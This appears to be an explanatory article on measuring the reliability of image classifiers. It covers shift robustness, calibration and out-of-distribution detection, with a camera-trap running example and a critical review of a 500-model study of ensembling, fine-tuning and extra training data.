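# Which Training Interventions Improve Several Reliability Properties at Once: Data Scale, Ensembling and Fine-Tuning from Large Pretrained Models

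## What the reliability properties are and how they are measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, or tissue samples by whether they contain a tumour. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly. But a classifier that is accurate on familiar data may still do worse when the camera or the hospital changes, give wrong answers with high confidence, or assign a label to an input that fits none of its categories. Researchers study these failures under the headings of robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, respectively.

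Each property has its own methods and benchmarks. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers often improved one property without measuring the effect on the others. They scored more than 500 models on five properties (the three above, plus accuracy on familiar data and resistance to deliberate attack) and averaged the results into a "holistic reliability score". Common measures of the same property can disagree, so whether a training choice helps several properties at once depends partly on which measures are used.

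### A running example from camera traps

A camera trap is a fixed outdoor camera that takes a photograph when it detects heat or motion. Ecologists train classifiers on photographs from existing cameras and use them on photographs from new ones. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes of data, includes a dataset for this task with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries and 182 possible labels, including "empty".

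In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new data from the same source as the training data. *WILDS* measured it by training a classifier on photographs from 243 cameras and testing it on photographs that the same cameras took on other days. The classifier labelled 75.7% of them correctly. Shift robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the source changes but the task stays the same. On photographs from 48 cameras not used in training, the classifier's accuracy was 71.6%.

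The four-point loss in accuracy can understate the decline, because about a third of the photographs are empty and a classifier can get many of its correct answers from those and from common species. The team therefore relied mainly on macro F1, which gives each species a score that falls with both missed animals and false identifications, then averages the scores so that a rare cat counts as much as a common antelope. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Results also depend on which cameras are used for testing. On another group of 32 unseen cameras, accuracy was only 62.7%, partly because fewer of their photographs were empty. Across three training runs with different random seeds, accuracy on the 48 unseen cameras had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a one-point gain from a new training method could easily be due to chance.

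Current systems differ widely in accuracy at new sites. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested several on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, a regional classifier for 33 African animal groups whose training data included none of these photographs, identified the species correctly in 90.1% of them. SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, did so in 53.0%. But SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of the photographs, and for most of the rest it returned a coarser label, such as a genus or family. When it named a species, it was right roughly nine times in ten. Plain accuracy treats a coarser label the same as a wrong species, which is one reason to measure confidence separately.

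### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The literature uses "out-of-distribution" for two different situations. In the first, the input belongs to a known class but the conditions have changed. A wildlife classifier given a photo of an ocelot from a new camera should still label it an ocelot. In the second, no label is correct because the image shows a species missing from the label list or something unrelated, such as a microscope slide uploaded by mistake. The classifier should then decline to label it.

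*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, while the relation between an input $X$ and its label $Y$, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Semantic shift typically means new categories. Yang and colleagues note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model generalizes and semantic shift to test whether it can detect unfamiliar inputs.

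The conditions and categories in real photographs can change at the same time, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. Nightfall changes only the conditions, while a bicycle introduces a new category if the system has never had a label for bicycles. The camera-trap test in *WILDS* is labelled "OOD" but concerns changed conditions, because the team removed test photographs of species absent from the training set. It is still not pure covariate shift, because the mix of species also varies from camera to camera.

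The ambiguity matters in practice. Suppose a detector flags every photograph from a new camera. It works as an alarm that performance may have dropped, but as a filter in front of the classifier, it discards thousands of photographs that the classifier could have labelled correctly. Shift robustness concerns inputs like the familiar animal in a new place, while OOD detection concerns inputs outside the task.

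### Three ways to report robustness

Accuracy on the shifted data is the simplest measure, and it is the one that matters to someone about to install the classifier at a new site. But it combines how good the classifier was originally with how much the shift reduced its accuracy. Corso and colleagues divide shifted accuracy by ID accuracy, so a ratio of 1 means no loss.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took a different route. They plotted 78 ordinary models, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, by standard accuracy and by accuracy on a shifted test set. On several shifts the points lay close to a line once the axes used a logit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0 and 1. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gave this regularity its name. The line supplies a baseline $\beta$, the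 shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's ID accuracy, and effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

Shifted accuracy, the ratio and effective robustness can rank the same two models differently. In the invented example below, model A has the higher shifted accuracy and model B has the higher ratio. Either model could have the higher effective robustness, depending on the shifted accuracy of ordinary models with similar unshifted accuracy.

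| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Shifted accuracy | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ratio to ID accuracy | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Effective robustness if the baseline is 0.62 for A and 0.50 for B | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Effective robustness if the baseline is 0.55 for A and 0.53 for B | +0.05 | +0.03 |

Effective robustness helps show whether a method does more than make the model better in general. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing the size of a training set while keeping its distribution fixed changes accuracy but not effective robustness on the natural shifts studied. The extra accuracy is still useful. The measure also depends on a reliable linear trend, which may not exist. Corso and colleagues saw a linear trend for camera traps and satellite images, but much more scatter for tumour slides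 from different hospitals.

A method can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from applying a method to an otherwise comparable model, and want both numbers to be positive. In their results on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that on average they got more frames wrong than comparable models without that training.

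*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction, likewise reports two scores. "Quality" compares a model under shift with a naive baseline, and "stability" compares it with a counterpart trained without the controlled shift.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that have been slightly altered to cause errors, such as an ocelot photograph with invisible pixel changes that make a model label it "empty". The result depends on the attack and on how large a change the tester permits. Corso and colleagues ran a set of four standard attacks and allowed each colour value to change by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the measured score is an upper bound on true robustness. It is also not a substitute for measuring robustness to natural changes, such as a new camera. Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues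 often found that robustness to artificial image changes transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

### Calibration

A neural network produces one raw number, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Calibration is how closely the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier labels 100 photographs with confidence 0.8, about 80 of the labels should be correct. A classifier is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident where its confidence is lower.

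Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, drew attention to the problem by comparing an old 5-layer network with a modern one of 110 layers. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence matched its accuracy closely. They measured the gap with expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the differences in proportion to bin size:

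$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions on camera-trap images. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.8. The other 40 have confidence 0.6, and 26 are correct, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, would show this, but the ECE does not.

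ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04 although the classifier has not changed. A worse problem is that ECE can be perfect when the confidences are useless. A classifier that assigned a confidence of 0.74 to every one of these photographs would have an ECE of zero, but its confidences would not indicate which labels to check.

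The Brier score avoids this. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct label of example $i$ and 0 for every other label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

A simpler version of the Brier score compares only the confidence with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On this version, where lower is better, the original predictions score 0.194, the constant 0.74 scores 0.192, and the corrected confidences of 0.8 and 0.65 score 0.187. ECE is zero for both the constant and the corrected classifier, so it does not distinguish them. But the Brier score also improves when accuracy improves, so it is not a pure measure of calibration. Studies that report both are easier to trust. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), for example, checked its ECE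 findings against the Brier score, several variants of ECE, and negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability.

Developers can correct some miscalibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. A model with a good ECE on familiar cameras may still be poorly calibrated on new ones. Corso and colleagues found that calibration often worsened under distribution shift, so one needs to measure it on both familiar and new cameras.

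### Detecting inputs outside the task

An OOD detector gives every input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence. Two common alternatives use the logits $z_k$ directly. The maximum logit score is the largest $z_k$, and the energy score combines the logits of all labels as $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, with the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar.

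The maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, so it is 0.79 both for logits of 10, 8 and 8 and for logits of 4, 2 and 2. The maximum logit is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second, and the energy score is 10.24 in the first and 4.24 in the second. If unfamiliar photographs tend to produce small logits for all classes, the maximum logit and energy score retain useful information that softmax discards. Whether they do varies with the model and has to be tested.

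Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Suppose three familiar photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

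AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when calibration is very poor. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 0.90.

Detection scores depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs are used. In the same study, a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text distinguished tweets from newspaper sentences with an AUROC of 0.80, but its AUROC was only 0.61 for weblog text, which is closer in style to the newspaper. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs far-OOD or near-OOD depending on how much they differ from the training data. For the camera-trap classifier, a microscope slide is far-OOD and an antelope missing from the label list is near-OOD.

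AUROC also does not reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 10 photographs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones raises 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

### Scoring errors and outliers together

A classifier can give a bad label by misclassifying a familiar input, meaning one that belongs to a class on its list, or by labelling an input that belongs to none of them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating both kinds of error together. The system gives each input one score for whether it is familiar and another for whether its label is likely to be right, and accepts the prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system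 both accepts and labels correctly. DS-F1 ("DS" stands for "double scoring") is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at the best pair of thresholds. DS-AURC averages the lowest achievable rate of bad acceptances over all levels of coverage, where coverage is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts.

Two scores are useful because the usual measure of a model's total uncertainty cannot separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that this measure is high for both. A blurred photograph of an ocelot and a sharp photograph of a species missing from the training data may therefore get the same score.

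The joint measure can also reverse the ranking given by accuracy and OOD detection. Li and colleagues trained the same network in the standard way and with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised ID accuracy and improved the detection of far-OOD images, but it made the network worse at giving its own mistakes low confidence. The standard network did better on DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

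Double scoring does better partly because a search over pairs of thresholds includes every single threshold, so it cannot do worse. In a more informative test, thresholds were chosen on one set of unfamiliar images and then applied to another. Double scoring reached 26.0 out of 100, against 24.4 and 24.9 for the single scores. It would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images themselves, but users cannot count on that result if they don't know what inputs they will get. The gains were also much smaller for near-OOD inputs than for far-OOD ones. Neither measure covers shift robustness or the numerical accuracy of the confidence, so neither can replace separate scores.

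### The test for a joint improvement

Pretraining, fine-tuning and ensembling are the interventions that recur in the evidence. Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before training it on the task, and the saved weights are called a pretrained checkpoint. Fine-tuning means training that checkpoint further on the task's own data. The *WILDS* camera-trap baseline is already fine-tuned, since it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Ensembling combines several models, most often by averaging their predicted probabilities. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately, usually from different random seeds.

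An intervention counts as a joint improvement if it improves at least two of shift robustness, calibration and OOD detection, with no material loss in the third or in ID accuracy. The condition on ID accuracy is needed because the ratio of shifted to ID accuracy can rise just because ID accuracy has fallen. Deciding what is material calls for judgement, but a difference within the usual spread between random seeds counts as neither a loss nor a gain. The OOD comparison has to use the same unfamiliar inputs and the same detection score before and after the intervention. The test leaves out adversarial robustness because it concerns deliberate attacks, which many users of classifiers don't face.

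Suppose a new training method raises the camera-trap classifier's accuracy on unseen cameras from 0.72 to 0.78, cuts its ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 and leaves ID accuracy and AUROC unchanged. The method passes because it improves two measures without worsening the others. If AUROC also dropped from 0.83 to 0.70, the method would fail, and the developer would have to decide whether labeling known species more accurately was worth missing more animals of unfamiliar species.

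## Scoring an intervention on every property: a study of 500 models

In July 2023 Corso and colleagues scored common methods for making classifiers more reliable, testing each on every reliability property, including those it was not designed to improve. Across more than 500 models, ensembling, fine-tuning from large pretrained checkpoints and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) each improved several properties. Most other methods improved one property or none. The comparisons gave some methods an unfair advantage, so the evidence that a method helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

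### Three tasks with real shifts

The team chose three tasks from *WILDS* because they wanted shifts that occur in practice, and they chose image tasks so that they could use existing pretrained models. iWildCam is the camera-trap task. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the model identifies which of 62 kinds of building or land use a satellite image shows. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals, the validation patches from a fourth and the test patches from a fifth. The shift probably comes mainly from differences in how hospitals stain their slides.

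The training sets are fairly large. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports 129,809 images for iWildCam, 76,863 for FMoW and 302,436 for Camelyon17. Researchers still use the three tasks together. For example, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses them to test calibration under shift.

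Models with standard training lose a lot of accuracy on the two new tasks, as they do on camera traps. On Camelyon17, the *WILDS* baseline correctly classified 93.2% of patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% from the test hospital. On FMoW, a model's score is its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. The baseline scored 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for a model whose training set included some images from the later years.

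Corso and colleagues used plain accuracy on all three tasks, which makes the tasks easier to compare but loses information, such as the difference in accuracy between regions on FMoW. That gap appears only when the test images come from later years than the training images. In one example from *WILDS*, a model correctly labelled 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

### 521 models

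The *WILDS* researchers had already published 234 models for these tasks. The baselines came from ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training set. Others came from methods that use group labels, such as which camera or hospital an image came from, or from methods that add unlabelled images. For each method, the researchers tried ten random settings and used the best to train 3 to 10 models with different random seeds.

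Corso and colleagues trained another 287 models to cover methods missing from that collection, such as fine-tuning from large checkpoints. They drew the settings at random because tuning each model would have taken too much compute. Some models were poor for reasons unrelated to the method, so the team judged each method mainly by its best models.

### Five scores and their average

The team converted each property to a score on which 1 is best:

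| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| ID accuracy | Accuracy on 1,024 familiar images |
| Shift robustness | Shifted accuracy divided by ID accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on 128 attacked images divided by ID accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 minus twice the average ECE on familiar data and the three shifts |
| OOD detection | Average AUROC of four detectors |

The three shifts are the validation and test shifts from *WILDS* and a mild artificial corruption of the images. The calibration score doubles ECE because it divides it by 0.5, the ECE of a two-class model that is always certain and right half the time. An ECE of 0.08 on all four datasets therefore gives a score of 0.84.

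Three of the four OOD detectors score an input by its maximum softmax probability, its maximum logit and its energy, respectively. The fourth, ODIN, makes a small change to the input before computing the softmax, because unfamiliar inputs tend to respond differently to such changes. Which models score well often depends on the detector. Across models, the $R^2$ between the AUROCs of the energy and maximum-logit detectors was 0.96, but between those of energy and ODIN it was only 0.18. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other explains.) Averaging over the four detectors makes the score less dependent on any one of them.

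The holistic reliability score is the mean of the five scores:

$$s_{\text{HR}} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(s_{\text{ID}} + s_{\text{DS}} + s_{\text{ADV}} + s_{\text{CAL}} + s_{\text{OOD}}\right)$$

Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, but they used equal weights throughout.

Although the properties have equal weights, changes of the same size can affect the average differently. Cutting ECE by 0.05 adds 0.10 to the calibration score, while raising accuracy by 0.05 usually adds 0.05 to the accuracy score. On Camelyon17, all models had an ID accuracy above 0.7, so the team rescaled the range 0.7–1.0 to 0–1. A gain of 0.03 in accuracy therefore adds 0.10 to the score. Rescaling also magnifies chance differences. The ID accuracy of the *WILDS* baseline on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points across training runs, which becomes 0.17 on the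 new scale and about 0.03 in the five-part average.

### Which properties moved

For each group of methods, the team subtracted the best baseline's holistic score from the best score in the group. Averaged over the three tasks, the gain was about 0.12 for ensembling, 0.08 for fine-tuning and 0.08 for augmentation without adversarial examples. The properties behind these gains varied by task:

| Intervention | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
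|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling | All rose except OOD detection, which barely changed | All rose | All rose, but five models did worse than fewer |
| Fine-tuning from large checkpoints | All rose in the best models | All rose except adversarial robustness | All rose except adversarial robustness, which fell sharply |
| Augmentation | All rose in the best models, calibration most | Modest gains, mainly in calibration | Large gains in most properties |
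| Unlabelled data | Small gains in shift robustness and calibration | Gain in shift robustness | Gains in calibration and OOD detection |
| Subgroup-aware training | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Adversarial training | Adversarial robustness rose; ID accuracy and shift robustness fell | Adversarial robustness rose sharply | Little change |
| Temperature scaling | Calibration rose | Calibration rose | Calibration rose slightly |

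On iWildCam, ensembling gave the largest gains in ID accuracy and calibration, while fine-tuning gave the largest gains in shift robustness and OOD detection, and the highest holistic score. Ensembling did not change OOD detection there when the usual detectors used the members' combined output. Disagreement among the members can signal an unfamiliar input, but the team did not test this.

The fine-tuned models had been pretrained on ordinary labels, Instagram hashtags, captions, or images with missing patches to fill in, and all four kinds of pretraining helped. Larger models did slightly better on FMoW and slightly worse on Camelyon17. Corso and colleagues suggest that the fall in adversarial robustness on Camelyon17 may be due to the size of the fine-tuned models, but they did not test this. The fall lowered the holistic score on that dataset and is one reason why the average gain is smaller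 for fine-tuning than for ensembling. It is not evidence against a joint improvement, though, and fine-tuning did well on the other four properties on Camelyon17.

The team tried two forms of augmentation. RandAugment applies a random series of changes, such as rotations and colour shifts. AugMix blends several altered versions of an image and penalizes the model for giving them different predictions. Augmentation improved calibration more than any other property. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that funded the study, says in its summary, *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, that augmentation brought no clear improvement in calibration, but the paper's results contradict this.

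Augmentation may not explain the whole improvement, though. The random settings for these models also included label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty and so changes its confidence directly. Label smoothing may account for part of the scores of some of the best-calibrated models.

Training on unlabelled images gave less consistent results. The methods include self-training, in which a model labels new images and then learns from its own labels, and SwAV, which learns to group different views of the same image. SwAV worked especially well on Camelyon17, but the best method differed from property to property, so a developer could not pick one in advance. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the source of these models, also reports that such methods had limited success on the benchmark.

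Subgroup-aware training fell furthest short of its purpose. Group DRO, for instance, concentrates on the camera or hospital where the model currently does worst, to help it cope with new ones. Two related methods, CORAL and IRM, push the model to treat all groups alike. *WILDS* had already compared the three methods with ordinary training on each task. Only one of the nine comparisons showed an improvement on shifted data, with CORAL raising macro F1 on iWildCam from 31.0 to 32.8. Corso and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain in shift robustness, though they saw some sign of better calibration.

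Adversarial training was the only method that consistently raised adversarial robustness. It alters each training image to make the model fail and then trains on the altered image. Corso and colleagues used ten rounds of alteration per batch, which made training about ten times slower. Robustness improved most on iWildCam and FMoW. They speculate that tasks with many labels are easier to attack because a small change to an image can push it towards many wrong answers.

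Temperature scaling leaves ID accuracy and shift robustness unchanged by construction, and the team saw no strong effect on OOD detection or adversarial robustness. It improves calibration with little compute, but it does not improve several reliability properties at once.

### Different changes with the same average

A gain of 0.12 in the holistic score means that the five scores rose by 0.60 in total. The average does not show how that total divides among the properties. Suppose a model starts with a holistic score of 0.65. Three quite different changes would each raise it to 0.70:

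| | Start | Better calibration only | Small gain in everything | Attack resistance up, OOD detection down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Shift robustness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Calibration | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| OOD detection | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **0.70** | **0.70** | **0.70** |

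Only the small gain in every property is a joint improvement. The gain in calibration alone corresponds to a fall in average ECE from 0.15 to 0.025, which temperature scaling might achieve in minutes if the miscalibration is similar on familiar and shifted data. The last change would make an ecologist's model worse at detecting unfamiliar species, while protecting it against an attack that is unlikely on a camera trap.

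The shift-robustness score is a ratio, so it can also rise just because ID accuracy has fallen. CSET reports that fine-tuning slightly reduced ID accuracy, so the ratio probably overstates the gain in shifted accuracy for some models. ID accuracy did not fall for every model, since Corso and colleagues report in their own summary that the best fine-tuned iWildCam models improved on all five properties.

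### Are the properties independent?

Corso and colleagues also asked whether a model that does well on one property tends to do well on the others. They sorted the models into seven groups by method and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores. They then pooled the results for each task and computed the correlation between every pair of properties. Most of the $R^2$ values were below 0.2.

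Because the analysis subtracts group averages, it compares models trained in similar ways and cannot show whether changing the method improves several properties at once. Suppose ensembles have better calibration and shift robustness than baselines. Subtracting the averages removes that difference, so the analysis tests only whether the better-calibrated ensembles are also the more robust ones. Its result is therefore compatible with the finding that some interventions improve several properties together.

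An $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so the result does not rule out moderate relationships. Noisy measurements also push correlations towards zero, which matters most for adversarial robustness because few images were attacked. Corso and colleagues note that models with much higher or lower scores might show other relationships. Comparisons of models across a wide range of scale have found that several properties rise together.

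Shift robustness and calibration were positively correlated on all three tasks. The relationship was strongest among the fine-tuned models, with an $R^2$ of 0.57 on iWildCam, 0.42 on FMoW and 0.78 on Camelyon17. Part of the correlation may arise because three of the four ECE values in the calibration score come from the shifted datasets. If a model's accuracy drops on those datasets while its confidence stays high, both scores fall.

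The study attributes the generally weak correlations to underspecification. A neural network has so many adjustable parameters that many different settings of them fit the training data about equally well, so the data don't fully determine how the network behaves on other inputs. Two camera-trap classifiers might both be right on 76% of photographs from familiar cameras, one because it recognizes the animals' shapes and the other because it has learned which species appear against which background. Testing them on photographs from a new camera can reveal the difference.

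Corso and colleagues conclude that developers should measure every property they care about, because a property that nobody checks could take almost any value. They also conclude that methods that improve a single property are still useful, because developers may be able to combine them without harming the others. CSET adds that improving the measured properties may not improve the unmeasured ones, including performance in actual use.

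The evidence supports a fairly mild form of underspecification. *WILDS* found that results across training runs had an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 points on familiar data, excluding two datasets that score models on small subgroups. Strong underspecification would produce a much larger gap between the two. *WILDS* suggests that training on data from several cameras or hospitals, and choosing models on a separate set of shifted data, may have reduced the problem. The summary by Corso and colleagues goes too far in claiming that a model optimized for accuracy and calibration will generally do poorly on other measures. Weak correlations make the other scores hard to predict, but don't imply that they are low.

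### How far the comparisons support the conclusions

In their introduction, Corso and colleagues list "additional training data" among the interventions that improve the holistic score. However, none of their experiments varies the amount of labelled data, so the study doesn't show what effect collecting more would have. The nearest evidence comes from augmentation, which alters existing training images, and from adding unlabelled images, which gave mixed results.

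The ensembling result reflects three effects: combining models, selecting among candidates and correcting confidence. To make each ensemble, the team generated 50 random combinations of models, fitted weights for each on the ID validation set and kept the combination with the lowest validation loss. Some of the gain over the baselines therefore comes from selection, and some comes from the fitted weights, which also correct confidence. Even a one-model "ensemble" is the best of 50 candidates and has its confidence corrected, because its single weight multiplies all the logits by one number, which is exactly temperature scaling.

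Comparing larger ensembles with these one-model versions is the fairest way to isolate the benefit of combining models. On FMoW, most properties improved steadily as the ensemble grew. The pattern was weaker on iWildCam, with little difference between four models and five. On Camelyon17, most of the benefit came from selecting a good model. The average gain of 0.12 therefore overstates the benefit of combining alone.

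Comparing the best model in each group also favours groups with more models. Suppose the scores of two methods follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 50 models will beat the best of 5 by about 0.03 on average, just by chance. That is a sizeable fraction of the reported 0.08 for fine-tuning and augmentation, although the effect depends on the group sizes and the spread of scores. Comparing the averages of tuned models would avoid this problem, but the team chose settings at random, so averages of its models would be misleading too.

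The main difficulty with the fine-tuning comparison is its baseline. CSET describes the baseline models as randomly initialized, but the *WILDS* baselines for iWildCam started from ImageNet weights. On that task, the study therefore compares a modest pretrained network with larger ones trained on other, often much bigger, datasets. This comparison is evidence for choosing a better checkpoint but doesn't measure the benefit of pretraining over training from scratch.

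The fine-tuned models also differed from the baselines in other ways. Corso and colleagues kept most layers frozen, trained for at most five epochs (passes through the training data) and shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 448 by 448 in their augmentation experiments on iWildCam. Lower resolution may make small or distant animals harder to identify, which could explain some of the loss in ID accuracy that CSET reports. Because architecture, size, pretraining data and resolution all changed together, the study can show that the best fine-tuned models performed well, but not which of these factors was responsible.

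The OOD detection results cover only easy cases. For a camera-trap classifier, the unfamiliar inputs were satellite images, tumour slides, microscope images of cells and random noise, all far-OOD. Better detection of these inputs is useful if someone uploads the wrong file or a sensor fails. It gives little reason to expect better detection of an antelope species missing from the label list, which is harder and more likely to come up in the field.

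The adversarial scores are less precise than the others because the team ran the attacks, which are slow to compute, on only 128 images. If a model's true accuracy under attack is 50%, an estimate from that many images will typically be within about 9 points of it. This uncertainty is too small to explain the large effects of adversarial training on iWildCam and FMoW, and it changes the holistic score by only about 0.02. But it makes small differences in adversarial robustness between two models hard to interpret.

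Corso and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search the settings of each method thoroughly, so methods that showed no benefit, particularly subgroup-aware training, might work with better tuning. They also note that their five scores leave out fairness, privacy and interpretability, and that each score depends on one choice of measure. They set no thresholds for acceptable performance because these depend on the use. Aviation may require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while medicine sometimes accepts a much higher rate when the alternative is also risky. Because they studied only three tasks, all image classification, they recommend checking the findings again in each new domain.

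## Adding training data

Studies that vary the amount of labelled data agree that more data usually raises accuracy, though Corso and colleagues did not vary this amount. Robustness to distribution shift depends more on the source of the new data than on its amount. Larger pretraining sets also seem to improve calibration on familiar images, but there is little evidence about OOD detection.

### Four kinds of extra data

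"More data" can mean at least four things, and each could help a camera-trap classifier in a different way:

| Kind of data | Camera-trap example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples of the task | More labelled photographs from the same 243 cameras | Accuracy on familiar cameras, especially for rare species; less overfitting, which may also make confidence more accurate |
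| A larger pretraining set | Starting from a network trained on 13 million general photographs instead of 1.3 million | The visual features the network starts with, including some that the task's own data is too small to teach |
| Unlabelled task data | Photographs from new cameras that nobody has labelled yet | How well the model's features suit the new conditions, although a model that learns from its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes |
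| More varied sources | Labelled photographs from cameras in other habitats | Which cues the model relies on, and so how well it copes with new places |

A larger dataset often differs from a smaller one in more than size. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images as the usual ImageNet training set, ImageNet-1k, but it also covers 21,841 categories instead of 1,000. If a model improves after training on it, the cause could be the number of images, the range of subjects or the finer labels.

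Adding training data may not prepare a model for a shift if the new data lacks the relevant variety. Suppose 95% of the ocelot photographs in a training set come from cameras beside streams. A classifier can then do well by using a shortcut, treating a stream as a sign of an ocelot. Ten times as many photographs from the same cameras would not discourage this, because about 95% of the ocelots would still be beside streams. The classifier would get better at recognizing ocelots in odd poses, but it might still miss one on a dry ridge. If the original set has 1,000 ocelot photographs, adding 200 from ridges lowers the share beside streams to 79%, and the shortcut then causes many more errors during training. Night photographs from the same streams would also add variety, but they would not discourage the shortcut.

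Unlabelled photographs from the ridge might also help, though Corso and colleagues found that the gains from unlabelled data differed from task to task.

### Early evidence on quantity and variety

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, though the gains were small and uneven. One shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set built by closely following ImageNet's original collection procedure. A network trained partly on a Google collection of 300 million images reduced the drop in accuracy there from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so it did no better than its accuracy on ImageNet would predict.

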